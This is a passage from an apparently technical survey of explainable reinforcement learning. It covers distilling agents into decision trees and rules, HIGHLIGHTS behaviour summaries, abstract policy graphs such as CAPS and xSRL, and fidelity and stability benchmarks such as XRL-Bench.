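Even a copy that picks the teacher's action 99% of the time can deviate in most episodes, because an agent acts many times in each one. If errors are independent, the chance of completing 200 steps without a deviation is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To do so half the time, the copy would have to agree with the teacher on about 99.65% of steps. Real errors are seldom independent, and many are harmless, but a single error at a critical step can ruin the rest of an episode.

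Ross and colleagues give a bound on how much damage such errors can do. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits. Then for behaviour cloning,

copy's cost ≤ teacher's cost + T²ε

T is squared in the bound because the copy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps. With 200 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 400. An episode can't cost more than 200, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. In some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so the bound is not merely pessimistic.

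For DAgger, after enough rounds, at least one of the copies satisfies

copy's cost ≤ teacher's cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the states the copies themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher acts from then on. If u is 2, the same error rate adds only 4, plus the constant. But in CartPole, one wrong action can drop the pole and lose all later rewards, so u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

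VIPER's bound has no separate u because its weights already account for how serious mistakes are. The bound stays low as long as the copy is accurate in the states that matter most. Neither guarantee formally covers decision trees, because the proofs require a fitting method with properties that tree-fitting algorithms lack. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that VIPER's way of fitting trees is a heuristic.

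Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the error of behaviour cloning can grow in proportion to T instead of T². For this to hold, the copy must be trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the teacher's action a low probability. The teacher must also always take the same action in the same state, and the set of possible copies must include one identical to the teacher. A large network can plausibly meet the last condition, but a tree small enough to read usually can't reproduce a neural network exactly.

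Ranking copies by how often they agree with the teacher can even put the worse copy first. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, a teacher walks left along a corridor and turns down just before the end to collect a large reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. A copy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every square but one, yet it misses the turn and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the teacher.

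The loss that VIPER is built on is lower for the copy that always goes right. That makes sense if the copy will replace the teacher, but the copy misdescribes the teacher, which almost always goes left. Someone who wants an explanation therefore needs to check both the copy's return and its agreement with the teacher.

### How well recent copies perform

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, turned ten published agents into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. These are six of the results:

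| Task | Agent's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer (robot) | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did well in the simpler tasks but lost about half the return in the two hardest. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the limit on leaves caused the loss. Each leaf in an ordinary tree holds one fixed command, so imitating smooth movements takes many leaves. Bastani and colleagues' tree for HalfCheetah scored 4,014 against its teacher's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

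A formula in each region can describe smooth behaviour more briefly. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) uses a separate linear model in each region of the state space. Each region has a centre, and a state belongs to the region with the nearest centre (a Voronoi partition). Together, the models resemble a set of LIME explanations that cover the whole policy.

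The method starts with a single region and repeats these steps:

1. Run the teacher for an episode and assign each state to its region.
2. Train each region's linear formula to imitate the teacher's actions there.
3. From time to time, split a region if its formula fits badly. The state where the average error becomes too large is the centre of a new region, unless it is too close to the existing centre.
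4. From time to time, merge neighbouring regions whose formulas are nearly the same.

In the last part of training, the regions stay fixed and only the formulas change.

Deproost and colleagues tested this in a version of MountainCar where the car chooses how hard to push, from −1 (full force left) to 1 (full force right). The best copy has 32 regions. In the one centred on position −0.592 and speed 0, the formula is

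force = −0.375 × position + 3.004 × speed − 1.205

At the centre this gives a force of −0.98, so the car pushes left almost as hard as it can. The speed never exceeds 0.07 in either direction, so the speed term changes the force by at most 0.21. The copies' mean return over many training runs was 93.53, compared with 93.48 for the teacher.

In a second task, an agent crosses a square area to reach a goal while avoiding a pit in the middle. The best copy has 13 regions. The copies' mean return was 12.66, compared with 16.60 for the teacher. Most runs went fairly well, but more than 10% were outliers with an average return of about −8, and the agent sometimes failed to avoid the pit. Deproost and colleagues suggest using more regions or more complex formulas there. Compounding errors may also contribute, because the copies learn only from states that the teacher visits, as in behaviour cloning.

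Although the formulas are easy to read, Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between regions are hard to interpret, because a reader has to compare distances to all the nearby centres to find where a region ends. Both tasks have only two state features. With many features, "nearest" becomes less meaningful, and finding the nearest centre takes longer.

Logical rules describe states in words rather than with such geometry. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) starts with recorded states and actions and a vocabulary that someone has defined for the task. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions.

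In one task, two agents carry shelves around a simulated warehouse. The vocabulary describes what an agent is carrying and the direction and distance of shelves, goals and the other agent. One learned rule is to move forward if the agent is carrying nothing and a shelf that is ready for delivery is at most one square to the north. In another task, where a car crosses a junction, the rules show that the car sets its speed mainly by its distance from other vehicles and speeds up only when the way is clear.

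Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules fit with an activation rate for each action:

activation rate = times the agent took the action and the rules recommended it ÷ times the agent took the action

At the junction, the activation rate was high for speeding up and slowing down but lower for keeping the same speed. The car keeps its speed in very different situations, which a few rules can't easily describe. However, the activation rate doesn't penalise rules that recommend an action too often, so a rule that recommended moving forward in every state would have a perfect rate for that action.

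The method needs only the agent's recorded actions, so it works with any learning algorithm. It takes more work from the task's designer than an ordinary tree does, because a tree can use the existing state features, while the designer must define a new vocabulary for the rules.

### Whether people can read the copy

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can trace how a deep VIPER tree reaches a decision but can't realistically work through the tree themselves. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves chooses an action using only ten tests, which are a good local explanation. Understanding the whole policy means reading all 1,023 tests, so the tree is a global explanation that a person can't fully take in.

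Kohler and colleagues measured these two kinds of difficulty separately. They translated every copy into plain Python, then used the time needed to compute an action to measure how hard one decision is to follow, and the program's size to measure how hard the whole policy is to read. Trees were simpler than neural networks by the first measure, but some small networks were simpler than trees by the second. No type of copy offered the best balance of simplicity and return in every task, since a small network was best in Lunar Lander and a tree was best in Pong.

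One response is to prune the tree. Ringer and Tokic's most successful method runs the tree, counts how often the tree uses each node, removes the least-used nodes, and restores them if the return falls too far. In a continuous-action version of Lunar Lander, the full tree of 1,024 leaves had a return of 237, about 90% of the teacher's. The return was 164 with 126 leaves but 206 with only 32.

Pruning evidently changes how the tree behaves, and since the method checks only the return, a smaller tree may no longer act like the teacher. Rarely used branches may also contain the responses to emergencies, and the return check prevents their removal only if emergencies occur during the test runs.

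Another response is to split the explanation into several small trees. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this for a shield, a program that blocks an agent's actions when they are too likely to break a safety rule. A first tree classifies the state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in that kind of state. For example, the first tree might show that a state is critical because an obstacle is 3 to 10 metres away, and the second might show that only braking is safe because the distance is under 5 metres.

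In a driving task with three lanes, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree needed 555 nodes to represent it, but with the split, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second had 45 on average. These trees reproduce the shield exactly, so they add no errors that could compound. However, they explain only which actions the shield forbids, not how the agent chooses among the rest. The method also needs a model of the environment, which many developers don't have.

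A third response is that people don't have to read the whole tree if software can check it. Bastani and colleagues copied an agent that plays a simplified Pong against a wall into a 31-node tree. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a verification program found that it could miss the ball when play started near the edge of the screen. They added one node to correct this and then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

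The original network didn't make that mistake, although it might have made others. The flaw and the proof both concern the tree, so neither shows whether the network is safe. Being able to verify the tree is therefore a strong reason to use it in place of the network, but a weak reason to use it to explain the network.

### Whether the copy explains the agent

Several copies can match an agent equally well but provide different explanations. In the road-sign task, a tree that tests only the arrow and a tree that tests only the distance both match the car at every junction it visits. Only queries about signs that don't exist could show which tree is closer to how the network works, and DAgger never makes them because it queries the teacher only about states that some copy has reached.

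Two sets of rules may also differ only in wording. Veronese and colleagues define a syntactic distance, which compares the rules as written, and a semantic distance, which compares the actions they recommend in the same states. Rules learned at successive stages of the junction agent's training kept changing in wording after their recommendations had largely settled, so comparing only the text would have made the agent's behaviour seem less stable than it was.

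Like the rules derived from Shapley values, a copy may earn the same return as the original policy while acting differently. The robot's three-leaf tree has the same value as the robot's policy in every square, including the two in the top row where they choose different actions. In Ringer and Tokic's Lunar Lander experiment, the tree even earned far more than the policy it copied, and they suggest that the simpler policy generalised better.

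Surrogates can still be useful as explanations. The user can measure agreement separately in the situations that matter, and query the agent wherever two copies disagree. If both copies and the agent brake whenever a pedestrian is near, it may not matter that the copies use different tests. However, a readable copy can suggest which input the network relies on but cannot prove it.

### Pixels must first become objects

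A tree that tests single pixels would be unreadable, so a readable copy of an agent that plays from screen images needs a different description of the state. Bastani and colleagues' Pong agent took images as input, but its tree used seven numbers extracted from them, such as the ball's position and the paddle's speed. Saulières describes a method by Sieusahai and Guzdial that finds a game's sprites, the small pictures of characters and objects, and fits a tree to their coordinates.

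This translation limits what the copy can express. If the agent reacts to a flicker in the background, a tree whose inputs describe only balls and paddles can't include that reason. The tree may instead use an object that happens to move at the same time, which gives a plausible but wrong explanation.

Describing a game by its objects doesn't always make the problem small enough for a readable copy, either. Kohler and colleagues used versions of Atari games that list the objects on the screen. In this form, Pong has 20 features, and some fairly simple copies solved it. Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, has 180, and none of the copies solved it. The small neural networks also failed, so the difficulty isn't specific to trees.

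### Training a readable policy from the start

Many of these problems arise because the readable policy is a copy. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* therefore proposes SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly, so the tree that people read is the policy that earned the reward. SYMPOL adjusts the tree by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, and works within existing algorithms such as PPO.

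*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares this approach with training a network first and converting it into a tree. The conversion greatly reduced the reward in several tasks, including Lunar Lander and a version of Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pole upright. SYMPOL did better overall than DAgger and VIPER.

Kohler and colleagues found that readable policies don't always perform worse, though critics often assume they must. In Lunar Lander, copies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong, only sufficiently simple copies solved the game. Simplicity can help because it stops a policy from relying on accidental details of its training.

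However, a tree trained directly isn't necessarily small, and its features don't necessarily have meaningful names. A tree small enough to read may also be unable to perform a complex task. Ringer and Tokic also see an advantage in starting with a large tree, because the record of each cut shows what the policy loses as it gets simpler.

Training a readable policy directly is also less general, because the developer has to choose a suitable algorithm before training begins. It is attractive for a new agent whose state has a few named features. If a network is already in use, the developer can either replace it with a readable policy, which then needs its own tests, or explain it through a readable copy that may be wrong in places.

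## Global explanation by selected episodes and graphs of behaviour

A decision tree can give the robot's action in every square, but the reader still has to work out that these actions form a route around the pit. LIME and SHAP can't show the route either, because each explanation covers a single output. People who want to know what an agent does over time can watch selected clips of it or read a diagram of the situations it passes through.

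### HIGHLIGHTS: clips of the moments that matter

The obvious way to show an agent's behaviour is to play a full recording. But as Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out, a self-driving car may be stuck in traffic for an hour of it, and viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens. Their algorithm cuts the recording down to a few clips, much as sports scouts do with footage of players. It scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

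I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the state scores 0.2, because the agent will do about equally well whatever it chooses. If the Q-values are 10, 2 and −50, the state scores 60, because one action is far worse than the others. HIGHLIGHTS uses this score to choose which states to show a person. For an agent that always takes its best action, the score equals the weight VIPER uses to decide which states a copy of the agent must get right.

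The algorithm builds the summary while the agent runs:

1. Run the agent for 50 episodes, always keeping the latest 40 steps in memory.
2. Score each state when the agent reaches it.
3. Select the state if the summary has fewer than five clips. Otherwise, select it only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, and remove that clip.
4. Let the agent continue for 10 more steps, then save the latest 40 steps as the clip.
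5. Wait until 50 steps have passed since the selected state before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

These are the settings from the original study, and a user can change them. The surrounding steps are necessary because a single frame of Pac-Man beside a ghost doesn't show whether he escapes.

The five highest scores may all come from similar moments, such as narrow escapes from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, not with the lowest-scoring one. If a full summary contains two escapes that score 60 and 55 and a power pill that scores 20, and the agent then makes another escape that scores 58, the basic version removes the power pill. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps the power pill and replaces the escape most similar to the new one, but only if that escape has a lower score.

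### Agents with missing or misleading Q-values

The score needs a Q-value for every action, and even agents that learn Q-values may not provide useful ones. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to explain DQN agents that play the Atari version of Pac-Man. The agents have nine actions, some of which often have the same effect, such as "left" and "up-left". Two of the three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so they had little experience for learning the Q-values of those actions. An arbitrary low estimate for one of those actions could make an ordinary state look critical.

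The remedy was to measure a state's importance by the gap between its best and second-best Q-values. The state with values of 10, 2 and −50 now scores 8, regardless of how bad the worst action is. If two overlapping actions are both worth 10 and every other action is worth −50, the state scores 0.

PPO agents don't learn Q-values, but a developer can train a separate network to estimate them from recordings of the finished agent. This requires no access to the agent's own network. However, a competent agent rarely takes its worst action, so the recordings contain little evidence about that action's value, which affects the score most.

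Other scores don't use Q-values. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that select states the agent visits very often or very rarely, states where it is confident or indecisive, and states where V is higher or lower than in surrounding states. All of these can usually be computed for a PPO agent. But they measure different things from the HIGHLIGHTS score, since an agent can be confident even when its choice of action doesn't matter.

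If the actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, there is no list of Q-values to take the highest and lowest from. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that earlier summary methods all relied on discrete actions. Its method instead compares two robots and selects clips using a measure of how much their behaviour differs.

### Do the clips help people judge an agent?

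Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents each time they chose the better agent.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, from random clips, and from the first clips of the recording. The odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 12.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If half the choices had been correct with random clips, odds 2.4 times as high would mean that about 70% were correct with HIGHLIGHTS.

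The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. The best agent seemed to take more risks early in the game, and many participants counted this against it.

The second experiment, with 48 people, tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. In the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. The two versions didn't differ significantly in the other two comparisons. Both did better than random clips.

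People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out. The experiments tested only whether people could pick the higher-scoring agent. Someone could do this by noticing that one agent eats more ghosts, without being able to predict what either agent will do next.

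### Adding reasons to the clips

A clip shows what an agent does but not why. If Pac-Man turns left as a ghost approaches, the viewer naturally assumes the ghost was the reason, but the agent may have been heading for a pill. Huber's first user study tested whether saliency maps, laid over the clips in green, could show viewers why the agent acted as it did.

Three DQN agents learned from different rewards. One received the game's ordinary points, one received points only for power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants were divided into four groups, which saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and their picks were scored against an answer key. They then chose the better agent in each of the three possible pairs.

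| Group | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing the clips well made more difference than adding the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores with and without maps, and the choice of agent when there were no maps. The maps had no significant effect on either task. People who saw them wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

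These particular maps may be part of the problem. Replacing the weights in the network's last layers with random numbers changed the maps too little. Those layers turn what the network has detected on the screen into a value for each action, so the maps could show where the agent was looking but not why it preferred left over right. Viewers also found the maps hard to follow in video. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread highlighting as a sign of a thoughtful agent, when the agent hadn't learned what to look at.

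The result is therefore weak evidence against adding reasons to summaries in general. Septon and colleagues later used reward decomposition instead of the maps.

### What a selection hides

By design, HIGHLIGHTS gives a distorted picture of how an agent spends its time. Someone who sees five narrow escapes may conclude that the agent is reckless, even if they were the only ones in 50 episodes. Amir and Amir acknowledge that viewers can give particular events too much or too little weight, and recommend telling them how likely each situation is. Showing some random clips alongside the important ones would also help.

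The score can also miss a habit completely. The music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" too often probably has similar Q-values for different songs, so these choices would score near zero and HIGHLIGHTS would leave them out.

An omission is more dangerous when the agent misjudges the situation. Suppose that, in the state with Q-values of 10, 2 and −50, the agent hasn't learned that the third action leads off a cliff and estimates its value at 8. The state's score falls from 60 to 8, so the summary may leave out the cliff because the agent doesn't recognise the danger. Amir and Amir note that weak agents may fail to identify the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. This works if at least one of them has learned about the cliff.

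According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), HIGHLIGHTS can produce similar summaries for two agents of very different ability, because the most important moments are often the same for both and the agents may act alike in them. To compare agents, the paper instead selects situations where they disagree. This helps a developer see what retraining has changed, but it can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

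Using several criteria makes a summary less dependent on any one score, but a longer summary takes more time to watch. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared summaries that each used one of six criteria with a longer summary that included an example of each. Huber reports that summaries of this kind helped people identify where an agent spends its time and where it needs more training.

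### Choosing examples that teach the policy

Other methods design the summary around what a viewer will learn from it. Huber describes one by Huang and colleagues that picks examples from which another program could infer the agent's reward function, and one by Lage and colleagues that picks examples from which a program could learn to imitate the agent's actions. People predicted actions better when the examples suited the way they reasoned, but this seemed to vary with the context.

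*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a thesis that appeared online in August 2026, builds on the idea of inferring rewards. In one of its tasks, a taxi delivers a package on a grid. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and mud adds a penalty that the learner has to work out. Suppose the taxi always takes the route with the lowest total penalty. If it takes a five-move route instead of a three-move route through one muddy square, the mud penalty must be at least 2. If it crosses a muddy square elsewhere to avoid four extra moves, the mud penalty is at most 4. Two well-chosen routes narrow the penalty to between 2 and 4, while many other routes would add no information about it.

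In general, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as moves and muddy squares. Each demonstration rules out some of the possible weights *w*:

w · (features of the route taken − features of another route) ≥ 0

The teaching program keeps a model of which weights a learner might still think are correct, and uses it to choose the next demonstration. Between demonstrations, learners predict the robot's route in a new grid and see the correct route if they are wrong.

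Narayan tested whether two techniques from mathematics teaching would help learners. One group only predicted routes, another also explained their predictions, and a third first saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in an earlier study, such as cutting through mud because the penalty seemed small.

Of the 39 participants, 30 returned about a day later for a second test. The data supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The groups that gave explanations did slightly better on the second test than on the first, while the other group did slightly worse, but the difference wasn't significant. With only 8 to 12 people left in each group, the study could have missed a real effect. Learners who reasoned about costs and rewards generally predicted the routes best, though they may simply have been better at this kind of puzzle.

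This way of choosing examples requires more than HIGHLIGHTS does. Someone must express the reward as a weighted sum of features that the learner can see. The learner's inference also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which a trained neural network may not do. If a taxi took a longer route around mud by mistake, a careful learner would wrongly conclude that driving through mud carries a large penalty.

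### Abstract policy graphs

Five clips can't cover everything an agent does. An abstract policy graph is more complete because it divides all the recorded states into groups and shows how the agent moves between them. Each group is a node labelled with the agent's action, and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build the graph in four steps:

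1. Collect recorded transitions, and discard those where the current policy would have acted differently.
2. Put states where the agent takes the same action into the same group.
3. Find the feature that makes the largest difference to V within any group, and split that group by the feature. Repeat until no feature makes more than a chosen difference, ε.
4. Count how often the agent goes from each group to each other group, and turn the counts into probabilities.

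The method uses features with two values, 0 and 1. It measures the importance of a feature within a group by

(average V when the feature is 0 − average V when it is 1) × √(p₀ × p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states with each value. The sign doesn't matter when the method decides which group to split.

The robot on the three-by-three grid shows how this works. Grouping by action gives one node for "up", containing the start, one for "right", containing (1, 2) and (2, 2), and one for "down", containing (3, 2). Within the "right" group, V is 7 in column 1 and 8 in column 2, so the feature "is in column 1" has an importance of 1 × √(1/4) = 0.5. Topin and Veloso suggest setting ε to the smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-values. On the robot's route this gap is 1, so the group stays whole. The arrows are:

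| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1/2 |
| Right | Down | 1/2 |
| Down | End of episode | 1 |

The graph roughly describes the route, but it gets the number of moves to the right wrong. The real robot always goes right exactly twice. In the graph, this has a probability of only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the robot might go right once or five times. The error arises because the graph treats every state in a group as if it had the same chances of leading to each next group. Setting ε below 0.5 would split the "right" group and make the graph exact, but the graph would then have a node for every square on the route and would no longer simplify it.

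Topin and Veloso tested the method on tasks in which an agent makes a product from other items. Each feature records whether the agent has a particular item. In a task with eight items, one node contained all the states where the agent had items 2 and 3, and the action for that node was to make item 1. Anyone who knows that item 1 requires items 2 and 3 can check that this action makes sense.

In tasks with 15 items, which have 32,768 states, graphs built from 10% of the states correctly identified whether a feature mattered in a given state over 93% of the time. Graphs built from 80% of the states did so 98.7% of the time. Predictions of the agent's later actions were consistently correct when making an item always had the same effect. When chance was involved, predictions became gradually less accurate for actions further ahead. The graphs also stayed small, growing more slowly than the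 number of items as the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion.

The agents in these tests had exact value functions, which a trained neural network doesn't provide. If V is wrong, the method may separate states that belong together or fail to separate states that the agent treats differently. Even an exact V can be misleading, because two states with the same action and value may lead to different states. V is still easier to obtain than Q, since PPO agents usually learn it.

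A graph also gives part of the reason for an action. The features used to split the groups show what sets the current situation apart, and the arrows show what the action leads to. The robot goes up because this leads to the squares where it can cross safely, which an attribution for its current position can't express. But the graph shows only what usually follows an action, not whether the agent chose the action for that purpose.

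### CAPS and xSRL

The nodes of an abstract policy graph are combinations of feature values, which can be hard to read. CAPS (McCalmon and colleagues, 2022) describes its nodes in English. According to *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the user first supplies predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as "the robot is beside the pit". CAPS takes up to 500 steps from the agent's recordings and sorts the states into a hierarchy of clusters. It then chooses a level of detail that balances accurate transitions against readability, and labels each cluster by combining predicates with "and", "or" and "not". A node for (3, 2) might be labelled "in the last column and not beside the pit".

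CAPS doesn't show how dangerous a situation is. Shefin and colleagues therefore built xSRL, which adds estimates of the agent's future reward and the future cost of breaking safety rules to each node. xSRL trains a separate network for each estimate after the agent has finished learning, so it works with any fixed policy. If a second policy takes over in dangerous situations, the graph also marks each action as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy usually makes it.

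The tests of xSRL used two simulated tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In the first, xSRL's graph correctly predicted 63.4% of an ordinary SAC agent's actions. Its accuracy fell to 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent's actions, and to between 32% and 34% for agents with added safety mechanisms.

The risk estimates were also rough. The paper's introduction reports an error of less than 33.5%, but only one of the five cases in its results has an error that low. The errors in the other four range from 43.1% to 62.8%.

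In the user study, 270 people saw videos of an agent along with its risk and reward estimates, its CAPS graph, or its xSRL graph, which combines the other two. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Afterwards, they chose the safer of two agents.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Safer agent chosen (average) |
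|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70% |
| CAPS | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that xSRL was the most effective. The graph clearly seems to have helped, but the evidence that the added estimates helped is weak. xSRL tied with CAPS for unprotected agents and did slightly worse when people chose the safer agent.

xSRL's lead over CAPS for protected agents is also uncertain, because the published figures for CAPS conflict. The separate CAPS results for the study's three kinds of protection are 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%. These average 64.5%, but the published average is 73.7%. xSRL led by about 13 points if the separate results are right, but by less than 4 if the published average is right.

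### Carrying the methods over to a new task

The core calculations in HIGHLIGHTS and the graph methods are nearly task-independent. A program can subtract one Q-value from another or count transitions for a game, a warehouse robot or a power station. People do most of the remaining work when they prepare the inputs and interpret the results.

HIGHLIGHTS works best for visual tasks. Most people can follow a clip of Pac-Man after a short introduction to the rules, but a clip from a power station might consist of 200 changing numbers. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes summaries as unsuitable for tasks that aren't visual, such as personal assistance. That is probably too strict, since an engineer may be able to read a chart of the 200 numbers, though somebody would have to design the chart. *From Actions to Words* (2025) instead proposes written summaries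 of an agent's policy and compares them with HIGHLIGHTS in a user study.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also needs a measure of how similar two states are. Huber compared screens pixel by pixel, which is easy to do in any game. But two Pac-Man screens can be almost identical as images even though one is far more dangerous, for example because a ghost is one step away instead of three.

Graphs, by contrast, suit tasks whose state already consists of a few meaningful features. Huber notes that researchers had tested the surrogate graphs and trees he reviewed only on such states, and that images pose considerable difficulties for them. An abstract policy graph requires someone to convert speeds and distances into yes-or-no features, and CAPS requires someone to write the predicates. If nobody includes "a pedestrian is near", it cannot appear in any label, even if the agent's behaviour depends on it.

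## How explanations of agents are tested

An explanatory graph can look convincing even if its labels leave out something important, such as a pedestrian. Researchers can therefore test an explanation's fidelity (whether it matches the policy), stability (whether it stays much the same when nothing important has changed) and usefulness (whether it helps a person predict or correct the agent).

An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. A tree with thousands of nodes may match an agent almost perfectly and still be useless to a reader. The sentence "the agent tries to earn reward" is stable and true of most agents, but nobody could use it to predict an action.

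### A measure for each question

Fidelity and stability need different measures for different kinds of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | Measure of fidelity | Measure of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | How much the output changes when someone hides or alters the top-ranked features | How much the attributions change after a small change to the state |
| Readable copy | Share of states in which the copy and the agent choose the same action | Share of states in which two copies, fitted to different recordings, agree |
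| Graph | Error in the predicted actions and transitions | Difference between graphs built from different recordings |
| Selected clips | How well the clips represent what the agent does elsewhere | Overlap between selections from different sets of episodes |

These scores can't be compared across rows. If a copy agrees with the agent in 90% of states and an attribution changes the output by 0.9, those two numbers can't be used to judge which is more faithful.

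Usefulness has a measure that works for every kind:

gain = share of questions answered correctly with the explanation − share answered correctly without it

If people predict an agent's next action correctly 50% of the time without help and 70% of the time with a graph, the gain is 20 percentage points. The calculation needs only people's answers and a record of the agent's actions.

### XRL-Bench: fidelity scores that disagree

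*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods on four games whose states are lists of features, and five of those methods on two Atari games. One of the seven was the paper's own method, TabularSHAP, which trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the agent and then runs Tree SHAP on the trees. The attributions are therefore exact for the trees, but not necessarily for the agent.

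They scored fidelity in four ways:

- **AIM:** set the most important features to zero and count how often the agent still chooses the same action. A low score is good.
- **AUM:** do the same with the least important features. A high score is good.
- **PGI:** add a little random noise to the most important features and measure how much the output changes. A high score is good.
- **PGU:** do the same with the least important features. A low score is good.

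Each score combines the results for different numbers of altered features. These are some of the results for CartPole:

| Method | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high is good) | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

TabularSHAP does excellently on the first two scores. LIME's ranking is reversed on those scores, since hiding the features it ranks as important changed the action less often than hiding the ones it ranks as unimportant. But LIME is among the best methods on the last two scores, where TabularSHAP's ranking seems to be reversed.

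One reason is that the tests alter the state in different ways. Noise makes a small change, but setting a feature to zero can make a large one. Zero isn't a neutral value in CartPole, because it means a centred cart or an upright pole. Xiong and colleagues suggest that LIME did well with noise because its procedure resembles the test, in that both alter the input and measure the output for one chosen action. A fidelity score may therefore partly measure how closely an explainer's method resembles the test.

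Across the four games with listed features, TabularSHAP had the best AIM or AUM score in seven of eight comparisons. Its clearest success was in Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. TabularSHAP was the only method in that game for which hiding the important features had a larger effect than hiding the unimportant ones.

The comparison has some weaknesses. "Most important" can mean the largest value or the largest absolute value, and Xiong and colleagues calculated every score both ways and kept the better result. This could help methods that produce negative values, but not the two saliency methods, which never do. In Atari Pong, which has six actions, the agent kept its action only 15% to 17% of the time when the pixels rated unimportant were hidden. Random choice would give about 17%, so this score is weak evidence of which method is best there.

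### Stability and speed

For stability, Xiong and colleagues used a measure called relative input stability. It looks for the small change to the state that alters the explanation most:

RIS = largest value of (relative change in the explanation ÷ relative change in the state)

The stability ratio is the percentage change in the attributions divided by the percentage change in the state, so a lower ratio means a more stable explanation. If changing the state by 1% changes the attributions by 20%, the ratio is 20. TabularSHAP was the most stable method in an online basketball game (1.02), DeepSHAP in Lunar Lander (2.62) and Flappy Bird (7.36), and Integrated Gradients in CartPole (13.7). LIME was the least stable in the basketball game and Flappy Bird.

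A low ratio isn't always good. When a small change in the pole's angle makes the agent push the other way, a faithful explanation should change too. An explainer that gave every state the same attributions would score a perfect 0. Stability is therefore worth measuring only alongside fidelity, and preferably between states where the agent behaves similarly.

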